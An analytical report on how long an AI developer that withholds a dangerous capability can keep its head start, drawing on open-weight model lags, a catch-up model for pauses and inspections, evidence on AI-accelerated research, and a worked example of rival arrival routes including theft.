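Several sources describe a narrowing lag between open-weight models and the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It then fell to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the lag had narrowed over two years, to between 4 and 8 months. AISI's cyber figures and the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues also suggest that the lag has narrowed.

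The fall looks less steady with other starting points. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, a shorter lag than Kimi K3's two years later. Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two reports, and its cyber figure for October 2026 is at the upper end of AISI's range for July. The longest lags in these series often follow a major advance by a closed developer, and the shortest come just after a strong open-weight release. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new approach and others then work out how to copy it. Across these series, the lag has swung widely with no lasting trend since 2024. A hedger that measured it just after a strong open-weight release would underestimate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

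The capability gap grew in late 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5, and by September the difference was 3. Those figures come from older versions of the index, so they aren't comparable with later ones. On the new version, the gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 12 points in October to 18 in November, when Tom's Hardware listed scores of 47 and 65. Most of that increase came from the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

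In the same article, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. The estimate seems to be the internal DeepSeek projection described earlier, and nobody has published the method behind it. It covers Chinese models, or perhaps only DeepSeek's, while the lag of open-weight models depends on the best one from any country. K3.1 Pro trailed by only 93 days in December, although Moonshot may have finished most of its training before the new restrictions took effect.

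The lag could reach nine months in 2027, but it will probably be shorter. K3.1 Pro's score matches that of a closed model released on 1 September 2026, so its lag will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if it is still the best open-weight model then. Moonshot's next flagship may not be ready by that date, but Z.ai's could be. American developers are also not far behind. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it only 14 points below K3.1 Pro.

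## A model of how a follower catches up

In the skills that matter most to autonomous AI, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models. A rival that far behind would probably need longer than its lag to catch up with a hedger that had stopped, because part of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less and less left to copy once the leader stops.

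Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan writes about an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, but the same calculation works for a hedger that stops on its own.

### From a lead to a catch-up time

Let G be the capability gap between the leader and the follower. The follower's own research adds a points of capability each month. Diffusion, which here covers everything the follower learns or takes from the leader, closes a share d of the gap each month. The follower's speed is therefore a + dG. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap after t months is

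G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) e^(−dt) − a/d.

The catch-up time T is the value of t at which the gap reaches zero. Setting G(T) = 0 gives e^(dT) = 1 + dG₀/a, so

T = ln(1 + u) / d, with u = dG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan compares T with the raw lead L, which is the time the follower would need to cover the gap if it kept the speed it had before the halt. That time is G₀/(a + dG₀), and dividing T by it gives

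T / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

The two times are equal for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. The ratio is larger for followers that depend more on copying, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes and closing the rest of the gap depends on the follower's own slower research.

Gan's main example has a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress just before the halt. If one point of capability is a month of the leader's full-speed progress, the gap at the halt is 6 points. Each month, diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap, and the follower's own research adds 0.2 points. The gap falls from 6 points to 3.5 in the first three months after the halt, but the follower gains only 0.7 points in the last three.

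### Halting, slowing down or keeping full pace

A hedger could also keep improving its models more slowly, or keep developing at full pace and refrain from fielding the result. If the leader advances by v points a month, the gap moves towards a resting level of

G* = (v − a) / d,

at which the leader gains exactly as much each month as the follower does. If v is at least as large as a, the follower never draws level. If v is smaller, the resting gap is negative and the follower eventually overtakes.

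The table applies these formulas to the example above. The third column shows how long the leader could halt and remain ahead if it stopped a year from now. The last column shows how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

| Leader's pace | Resting gap (points) | Catch-up time a year from now | Follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −1.5 | none | 12 months |
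| Quarter of full pace | 0.4 | 5.1 months | 8.6 months |
| Half of full pace | 2.2 | 8.2 months | 7.3 months |
| Full pace | 6.0 | 12 months | 6 months |

A faster leader keeps a longer lead but also gives its rival more to copy. Suppose the hedger is just below the threshold for autonomous AI. If it halts, the rival takes 12 months to reach the same point, and the hedger's lead is then gone. If it continues at full pace, it stays ahead by 12 months of catch-up time, but the rival reaches the threshold in six months. This is the access effect again, sped up by the hedger's own progress.

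Keeping full pace also gives the hedger the shortest latency, because it has a finished system and only has to deploy it. But it still runs the risks of building that system. Gan separates the risk of having a capable model in use from the risk of training a stronger one with unknown properties, and assumes that each contributes half the risk of full-speed development. On that assumption, a developer that trains without deploying avoids at most half the risk.

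A hedger could make this posture more attractive by keeping its best models private, which would lower d. If d halved while the leader kept full pace, the resting gap would double to 12 points. The same secrecy would help a halted leader less, because under the constant-speed formula the follower would catch up in about 16 months instead of 12.

A leader that wants to slow down can cut its research sharply before it loses first place. In Gan's full model, research speed grows with the square root of compute. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace. The leader could match that speed with 0.13², or 1.7%, of its usual research compute. It normally spends half its compute on research, so about 0.86% of the total is enough to stay ahead. If the leader spends 0.5% on research and 25% on safety work, the follower overtakes it after about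 20 months.

However, if the leader gives research only the smallest share that keeps it ahead, the follower's catch-up time eventually falls to almost nothing, which leaves the leader no time to respond. With 5% for research, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months. The timing of the slowdown also matters. A limit on the risk a developer may take each month slows the leader most at the end, when its models are most capable, and reduces the follower's catch-up time to 1.5 months.

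### Why the time runs out when both sides pause

Gan's central result is that if both countries agree to stop improving their models, the catch-up time falls even though the gap stays the same. Both keep buying chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes development in the second year has far more compute than it would have had at the start.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, research speed at a given capability then doubles every year. In the simple formula, each year of pausing therefore doubles a and halves u, which lowers the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. The full model, in which compute also keeps growing during the catch-up and better models speed up research, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

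The fall is steeper for followers that depend less on copying. All four followers in the next table start six months behind the leader.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After one year of pause | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion (main example) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| No diffusion, own research keeps pace | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
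| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The follower with equal compute needs less than six months to cover six months of the leader's progress because it has more chips now than the leader had when making that progress. If two countries are equally far behind on every test, one can take almost three times as long as the other to close the gap, depending on how many chips each owns.

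A leader can't spend the whole catch-up time discovering the secret project, because restarting also takes time. The *response window* is the catch-up time minus the restart time. If restarting takes two months, the window in the main example is 10 months at the start, 6.6 after a year and 3.7 after two. An inspection system that takes eight months to find a secret project would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

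Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, mw has to reach a fixed value that depends on how tempting cheating is, so halving the window doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs. In Gan's example, once the window falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If the leader can restart at once, the window reaches that point in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start.

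Those dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country values survival and strategic control. But in the model, the window shrinks whenever the follower does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing.

A leader that pauses because it thinks AI is dangerous also has trouble making its threat to restart credible. The threat deters a rival only if the leader would be better off restarting than letting the rival go ahead. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance, so the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach of the agreement. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. A hedger that holds back because it doubts that anyone can control autonomous AI has a similar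 problem, because a rival may guess that it would never use its head start.

### What lengthens the catch-up time

A hedger can try to slow a rival's copying or the rival's own research. Gan tested three ways of doing this in the full model. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Better security and limits on distillation would slow diffusion, while chip controls would mainly slow the follower's own research.

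Halving diffusion makes the follower take much less than twice as long to catch up. The follower progresses more slowly in the early months, when it has the most to copy, but the last part of the catch-up depends on its own work in either case.

For small changes, the simple formula shows which measure helps more. A 1% cut in a adds about 1% of the raw lead to the catch-up time, and a 1% cut in d adds about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead were 4 months and the catch-up time still 12, the follower would depend more on copying, and a cut in d would add about twice as much time as the same percentage cut in a. With a raw lead of 8 months, the cut in a would add about twice as much.

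### How far to trust the numbers

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model. Like the 6-month lead, it comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group judged that the United States was about 4 to 8 months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Its reason was that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, but it gave no measurement. The model can therefore show what must be true about diffusion if a halted leader has a year before the follower catches up, but it isn't evidence that the leader has that long.

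Small changes in the assumptions change the results a good deal. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a lead of 8 months implies that diffusion supplies 58% of the follower's progress, and a lead of 4 months implies 94%. With a 6-month lead, a 58% share would give a catch-up time of 9 months, and a 94% share would give 18 months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time an actor would need to reach a given AI capability among its open research questions, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

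The assumed follower also looks weak in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. Under the square-root rule, a country with a tenth of the compute would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's pace if it used its chips equally well, compared with 13% for Gan's follower. For followers that also trail by six months, Gan gives a catch-up time of 9.1 months if they do their own research at 27% of the leader's pace and 7.6 months at 42%. A tenfold compute gap would therefore suggest a catch-up time of eight or nine months instead of twelve.

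The internal DeepSeek estimate described earlier provides a rough check on diffusion. According to that estimate, the company is three to six months behind now and would be nine months behind if American companies blocked distillation completely. Since the resting gap is proportional to 1/d, distillation would make up between a third and two thirds of all diffusion, which is plausible and fits the assumption that copying matters a lot. But the estimate is third-hand, and it doesn't show how quickly a rival would catch up with a leader that had stopped.

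Catching up may also matter less than the model suggests. Gan considers a 36-month pause in which the follower advances from the first day while the leader waits until the end. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months, but the leader still completes its most advanced system first, in month 39.6, because it has more compute and the follower has nobody left to copy. Being overtaken is a disaster for the leader only if a temporary advantage is worth having. It probably is in the case of a hedger, which stopped just short of the capability it fears, so a rival that goes slightly further has autonomous AI.

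### A release is a jump

The formula models diffusion as gradual, which fits published papers, distillation and staff who change jobs. But a developer that publishes its weights gives followers a whole model at once.

Suppose a third party releases a model that closes 80% of the gap on the day the leader halts. The gap falls from 6 points to 1.2, and u falls from 3.9 to about 0.8. The constant-speed catch-up time becomes

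T = ln(1 + 0.2 × 3.9) / 0.133 ≈ 4.4 months,

instead of 12. The last fifth of the gap still takes more than a third of the original time, since the follower has to cover most of it by its own research. That remaining time is the hedger's protection against a release, and it is longest for followers that are poor at research.

A release does more damage late in a pause. After two years of growing compute, the follower's own research is four times as fast, so the same release would leave it only about 1.3 months from catching up. If the leader needed two months to restart, it would have to begin before anyone broke the agreement to restart in time. A release that matched or exceeded the leader's model would reduce the catch-up time to zero whenever it happened.

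The calculation overstates the effect if the follower can't put the model to use quickly, and understates it if the released model is good at AI research, because *a* would then rise as well.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write their code, run their experiments and check the results. If better models speed up this research, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

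The full model includes such a feedback, taken from Gan's earlier paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Its capability scale runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts at almost everything. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A leader at full speed covers the first half in about 15 months and the second in about 3. A hedger that stopped halfway would have little work left, but so would a well-equipped rival that reached the same point.

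Gan takes the 18-month total from the AI Futures Project. Its members' median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but they also give a one-in-ten chance that it takes at least several years. Doubling the total to 36 months hardly changes the catch-up time during a pause, which still falls to 5.8 months after two years.

The most detailed evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to confidential data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed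 about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models tend to improve fastest on those. Outsiders can't determine the true speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which suggests that it considers its methods easy to copy.

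Employees report much larger gains than the measurements show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. Someone who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some of the extra code may not be worth much. In June, when staff estimated a fourfold gain in output, Anthropic said the figure was probably too high, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*.

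A doubling of speed also doesn't mean that the process can sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that. If that means each gain in research speed brings a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, an initial 10% improvement would grow to between 11% and 12.5% and then stop. Naam calls for better data and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

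Better training methods could explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. That speedup can be explained without AI doing any of the research. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, and METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with progress over a period that already included them, so they probably explain less of METR's result than of Epoch AI's.

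AI systems still do badly at directing research. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents handled the reading, the software and hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' original authors, acting as conference reviewers, scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents kept following lines of work that had failed, even when they had identified the problems in their own reviews. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has trained newer models since.

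This agrees with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic had not yet made highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in this. The evidence is thinner outside Anthropic. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that the leading developers publish no systematic figures on how much of their progress comes from AI. On this evidence, a hedger should expect research to go perhaps one and a half to two times as fast as it did in 2025, and has no good grounds yet for expecting a runaway process or for ruling one out.

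Even a doubling of research speed would matter in the catch-up formula, but the effect depends on who gets it. If only the leader's pace doubled, the resting gap would grow from 6 points to 13.5. The follower would still be less than seven months behind, because the leader would cover those points twice as fast. A hedger that has halted gains no lead from faster research, while its rivals can use any models they can buy or download. If the follower's research became twice as fast after the halt, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.2, the same reduction that a year of growing compute causes in the simple formula. Both together would cut it to 5.1 months.

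A cautious hedger may also refuse to use its AI for research, since AI that does research without people is one of the capabilities it fears. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. When Gan applied such a delay only to the leader, the follower caught up in as little as 3.9 months, compared with 9.9 months when both sides raced at full speed.

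## How to estimate the lifetime of a head start

No published study appears to estimate directly how long a hedger can wait. The closest research is on how long a developer should withhold a new model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) calculates how long defenders should have a model to themselves before its public release. In its example, leaving attackers one generation behind cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how soon an adversary gets a substitute for a withheld model by developing, stealing or distilling one, or by waiting for another developer to release one. The delay ends when the fastest of these routes succeeds. Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how often attempts to steal model weights succeed.

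The same idea works for a hedger. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the months until a rival has a working system by training its own, by adapting released weights, and by copying or theft. If H is the hedger's own latency, the longest it can wait before starting work is

W = min(A₁, A₂, A₃) − H.

To estimate W, the hedger (1) chooses the capability it is worried about and a test for that capability, (2) estimates H, (3) estimates when rivals would reach the capability by each route, (4) subtracts H from the earliest of those times, and (5) assigns probabilities and revises them as news comes in.

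### The test and the hedger's own latency

A general index is a poor test for a particular danger, as Kimi K3's weakness at hacking showed. High scores can also overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index. A hedger that fears autonomous cyberattack would do better to build its own long simulated attacks, keep them secret so that nobody can train on them, and fix the pass mark in advance.

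The hedger's latency is the total time taken by the steps that must happen in sequence, counting only the slowest of any that run in parallel. Suppose the last stage of training takes five weeks, testing takes two and deployment takes one. Legal authorisation takes three weeks but can run alongside training, so the total is eight weeks. If the authorities won't begin until they have seen the test results, the total rises to eleven weeks.

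The time needed for testing and authorisation is easy to underestimate. Measuring a single model on METR's tasks takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4. A government can also stop a finished system, as the US government briefly did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The best way to find H is probably to rehearse everything up to the final step, including the decision.

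A longer period of exclusive access helps defenders little if they deploy protection much more slowly than the adversary finds a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy their protection and the adversary needs three months to find a substitute. A year of exclusive access then gives the defenders an 11% chance of being ready first. With unlimited exclusive access, the chance is still 11%, to the nearest percentage point, because the adversary nearly always finds a substitute within the first year.

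### When rivals arrive

For the first route, the affordability formula gives the date when a rival could pay for its own training run. If the rival is a large state, the formula can overestimate how long the hedger's head start will last. For a tenfold gap, about the size of America's advantage over China in AI computing, it gave 13 to 15 months at the middle rate of algorithmic progress. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those measured lags reflect everything Chinese developers gained by copying, so they are a better guide than the formula for a rival that can also copy.

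For the second route, the hedger adds the lag of open-weight models to the time a rival needs to adapt the weights. Theft has no expected date, so it is better to estimate its probability per month.

When the timing of several routes is uncertain, the earliest of their average dates is too late an estimate of when the first one will succeed. If two independent routes each have a constant monthly chance of success and each takes 12 months on average, the first success comes after 6 months on average. Commey's model accounts for this by adding the rates of all the routes. It also assumes that nothing affects several routes at once, which is doubtful here because new limits on chips would delay both a Chinese rival's own training and the next Chinese open-weight release. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so a hedger that treated these two routes as independent would count some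 models twice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company that the hedger doesn't regard as a rival reaches the dangerous capability today with a closed model. The hedger has stopped two months short of it. A rival would take 15 months to train its own system. An open-weight model should match the closed one in 4 to 7 months, the range AISI measured for hacking skills, and the rival would need another month to adapt it. The rival could therefore have the capability in 5 to 8 months by using the open-weight model. Because the hedger needs two months to finish its own system, it can wait 3 to 6 months before resuming work.

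The count begins when the closed model reaches the capability. If that happened two months ago, the hedger has only 1 to 4 months left. If nobody has reached it yet, the hedger has to add its estimate of how long that will take. If the first developer to reach it is a rival, the head start is already gone.

If the rival also has a 2% chance each month of stealing a system it can use immediately, the chance of a theft within six months is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. The next table combines this risk with the open-weight release, assuming the release is equally likely at any time between months 4 and 7.

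| Hedger starts after | System ready | Chance that a rival is first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Month 2 | 4% |
| 2 months | Month 4 | 8% |
| 3 months | Month 5 | 10% |
| 4 months | Month 6 | 41% |
| 5 months | Month 7 | 71% |
| 6 months | Month 8 | 100% |

The range of 3 to 6 months is a poor guide by itself. Waiting three months is nearly as safe as waiting two, but a fourth month quadruples the risk.

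Which input matters most depends on how much risk the hedger accepts. The next table changes one input at a time and shows the longest wait for a hedger that accepts a 50% chance of coming second and for one that accepts a 10% chance.

| Change | Wait at even odds | Wait at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months | 3.0 months |
| Rival trains its own system in 10 months | 4.3 months | 3.0 months |
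| Open-weight lag is 8 to 10 months | 7.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Rival needs 3 months to adapt the weights | 6.2 months | 3.2 months |
| Chance of theft is 4% a month | 4.1 months | 0.6 months |
| Hedger needs 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.0 month |

At even odds, the open-weight lag matters most. The table's 8 to 10 months are the lag on private tests, and they add three and a half months to the wait. They add only about a week for the cautious hedger, because the chance of theft alone reaches the hedger's 10% limit after 5.2 months. Doubling the chance of theft removes most of the hedger's wait. The chance of theft is therefore the input that matters most to a cautious hedger, but it has the least evidence behind it.

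The rival's own training matters in this example only if it takes less than eight months. At any level of risk, each month the hedger cuts from its own latency gains it a month, and latency is the input it can do most about. If the hedger tested its system for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, it would need at least six months, which would leave it two months to spare at best and make it a month late at worst.

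### Whether public lags apply to a held-back system

The lag of 4 to 7 months comes from comparing models that people outside the company can use. Rivals can't distil a model that its developer keeps internal, so withholding a model should lengthen the lag, and some developers may do so for this reason. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what they expected companies to do with models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One thought that a company would withhold its largest model, partly to stop rivals from distilling it, and sell cheaper models that it had distilled itself.

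There is little evidence on how much time this adds. The DeepSeek projection of a nine-month lag assumes a complete block on distillation. In the worked example, that lag would let the hedger wait eight months, ignoring theft. But the hedger gets this benefit only if nobody else sells an equally capable model, and in the example somebody else does.

Release dates also hide the time that models spend inside a company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. The time between two developers finishing comparable models is

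public lag + leader's private period − follower's private period.

If the public lag is 5 months, and the leader held its model for 4 months before release while the follower held its own for 1, they finished their models 8 months apart. A hedger that has just finished a model in private might therefore have a longer head start than the public lag suggests.

The same private periods can also hide a rival's progress. If a rival's best public model is five months behind the hedger's system, but its best unreleased model is four months ahead of its public one, the real lead is one month. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders find it especially hard to assess the most advanced unreleased models, and therefore how much damage an adversary could do by stealing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that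 companies can use such models to speed up work on their next ones, so decisions outsiders can't examine affect when later public systems appear. Current rules may not reveal these models either, because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear.

This secrecy may not last. The interviewed researchers mentioned pressure to make money from new models, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about results. Still, a hedger can't count on its rivals to leak. It seems safest to use the public lag without adjustment and to add time for the lack of distillation only when no comparable model is on sale.

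### Turning months into capability

A hedger may also want to know how capable a rival would be if it came second. METR's time horizon offers a rough conversion. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If this length doubles every d months, a model that trails by L months has a horizon shorter by a factor of

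2^(L/d).

If the length of tasks that AI systems can manage doubles every four months, the hedger's system can manage tasks twice as long as a rival's that is four months behind, and about 3.4 times as long as a rival's that is seven months behind. If the hedger's system could manage tasks that take a person 40 hours, the rival's could manage 20-hour tasks with a four-month lag, or tasks of about 12 hours with a seven-month lag.

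A general index can serve the same purpose. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score C predicts the horizon fairly well, with

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

and an R² of 0.85, which means that the score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other. By this formula that is a factor of two in task length, or a little over four months.

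When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference. A lag of eight months was a factor of 2.2 at the old doubling time of seven months, while a lag of only five months is a factor of 2.4 at a doubling time of four months. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* about K3, which he guessed was six months behind: "less months than before, but the months are denser now."

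In 2026 this conversion became much less reliable at the frontier. The best models solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a difference of 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, so the uncertainty about one model was greater than most estimates of the lag. METR also tests only some models, and its list of additions between December 2025 and May 2026 includes no open-weight models.

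On 20 November, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new results show that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.2-fold difference in task length.

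The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's records of its own work, in which the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

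The horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. METR explains that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third. A rival's model with half the hedger's horizon might therefore be fully reliable at the attack the hedger fears. The conversion is useful for comparing two models on the same kind of work, but the hedger's own test better shows whether a rival has crossed the threshold.

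### A trend line that failed

*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), from about June 2026, plotted the lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a co-founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this forecast seriously. He repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in programming had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

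Others expected the lag to disappear. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, AiEnsured's technology chief said that catching up had once taken ten months and now took four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all."

On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Unlike Dborin, he used an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its main index in October, so nobody could extend the original line on the same scale.

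These figures would have led the hedger in the worked example to very different decisions. With the trend line's lag of zero, the rival would need one month to adapt the weights and the hedger would need two, so waiting would already have failed. With the measured 93 days, the hedger could wait about two months, and with the flat average, almost four. The trend line was further from the measurement, but the flat average was also wrong, and it made the hedger's position look safer than it was. If the estimate is too short, the hedger needlessly fields a system it considers dangerous, and if it is too long, the hedger comes second.

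Measured lags are also weak forecasts because the usual measure looks backward, to when closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes this from the forward-looking figure, the time until open-weight models match today's best closed model. A hedger needs the forward-looking figure, which nobody can know until the match happens. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a level that closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* notes that Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long that nine-point lead would last.

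Gaps that are still open can set a minimum. No open-weight model had clearly matched the hacking advances of April 2026 by October, so the lag for that capability was already about six months and still growing. A hedger that averages only closed gaps leaves out such cases and may underestimate how much time it has. The sources also disagree on the trend. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, while Dborin's line fell over the same period. A hedger should therefore use the whole range of recent lags for its own capability rather than extrapolate any of these trends.

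### Signs that should change the estimate

The most useful signs come before the weights are released. In the worked example, the rival can use the weights one month after publication and the hedger needs two months to prepare, so the hedger has to start at least a month before publication. Moonshot put K3 on sale eleven days before it published the weights. A hedger that waited for the sale would have started almost three weeks too late. Earlier evidence includes announced release dates, large training runs, or an open-weight model that passes part of the hedger's own private test. For example, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese companies were releasing models more often and that MiniMax planned one with 2.7 trillion parameters as early as that quarter.

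After a break-in at any company with comparable weights, the hedger should raise the estimated monthly chance of theft. If the company confirms a theft, the hedger should assume that the thief will catch up as soon as it gets the weights running. The estimated lifetime also shortens when another company starts selling a model with the dangerous capability, because rivals can begin to distil it that day.

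Faster research shortens every route to catching up that depends on new training. A falling doubling time on METR's tasks would be a noisy sign of this. Success at work that needs judgment might be a better sign. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, AI would be closer to directing research as well as carrying it out, and a rival with access to such a model could catch up much sooner.

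If a rival stops publishing, its measured lag will grow whether or not its progress has slowed, and a hedger that relies on public scores will think it has gained time. One of the interviewed researchers called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information." Unless the hedger knows that the rival has lost chips or staff, it should keep the earliest date in its range of arrival dates and make the latest one later.

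Good reasons to lengthen the estimate include a confirmed delay to the next strong open-weight model, or defences against distillation at every company that sells a comparable model. The hedger's own progress counts too. If a rehearsal shows that the hedger needs six weeks instead of eight, it can wait two weeks longer.

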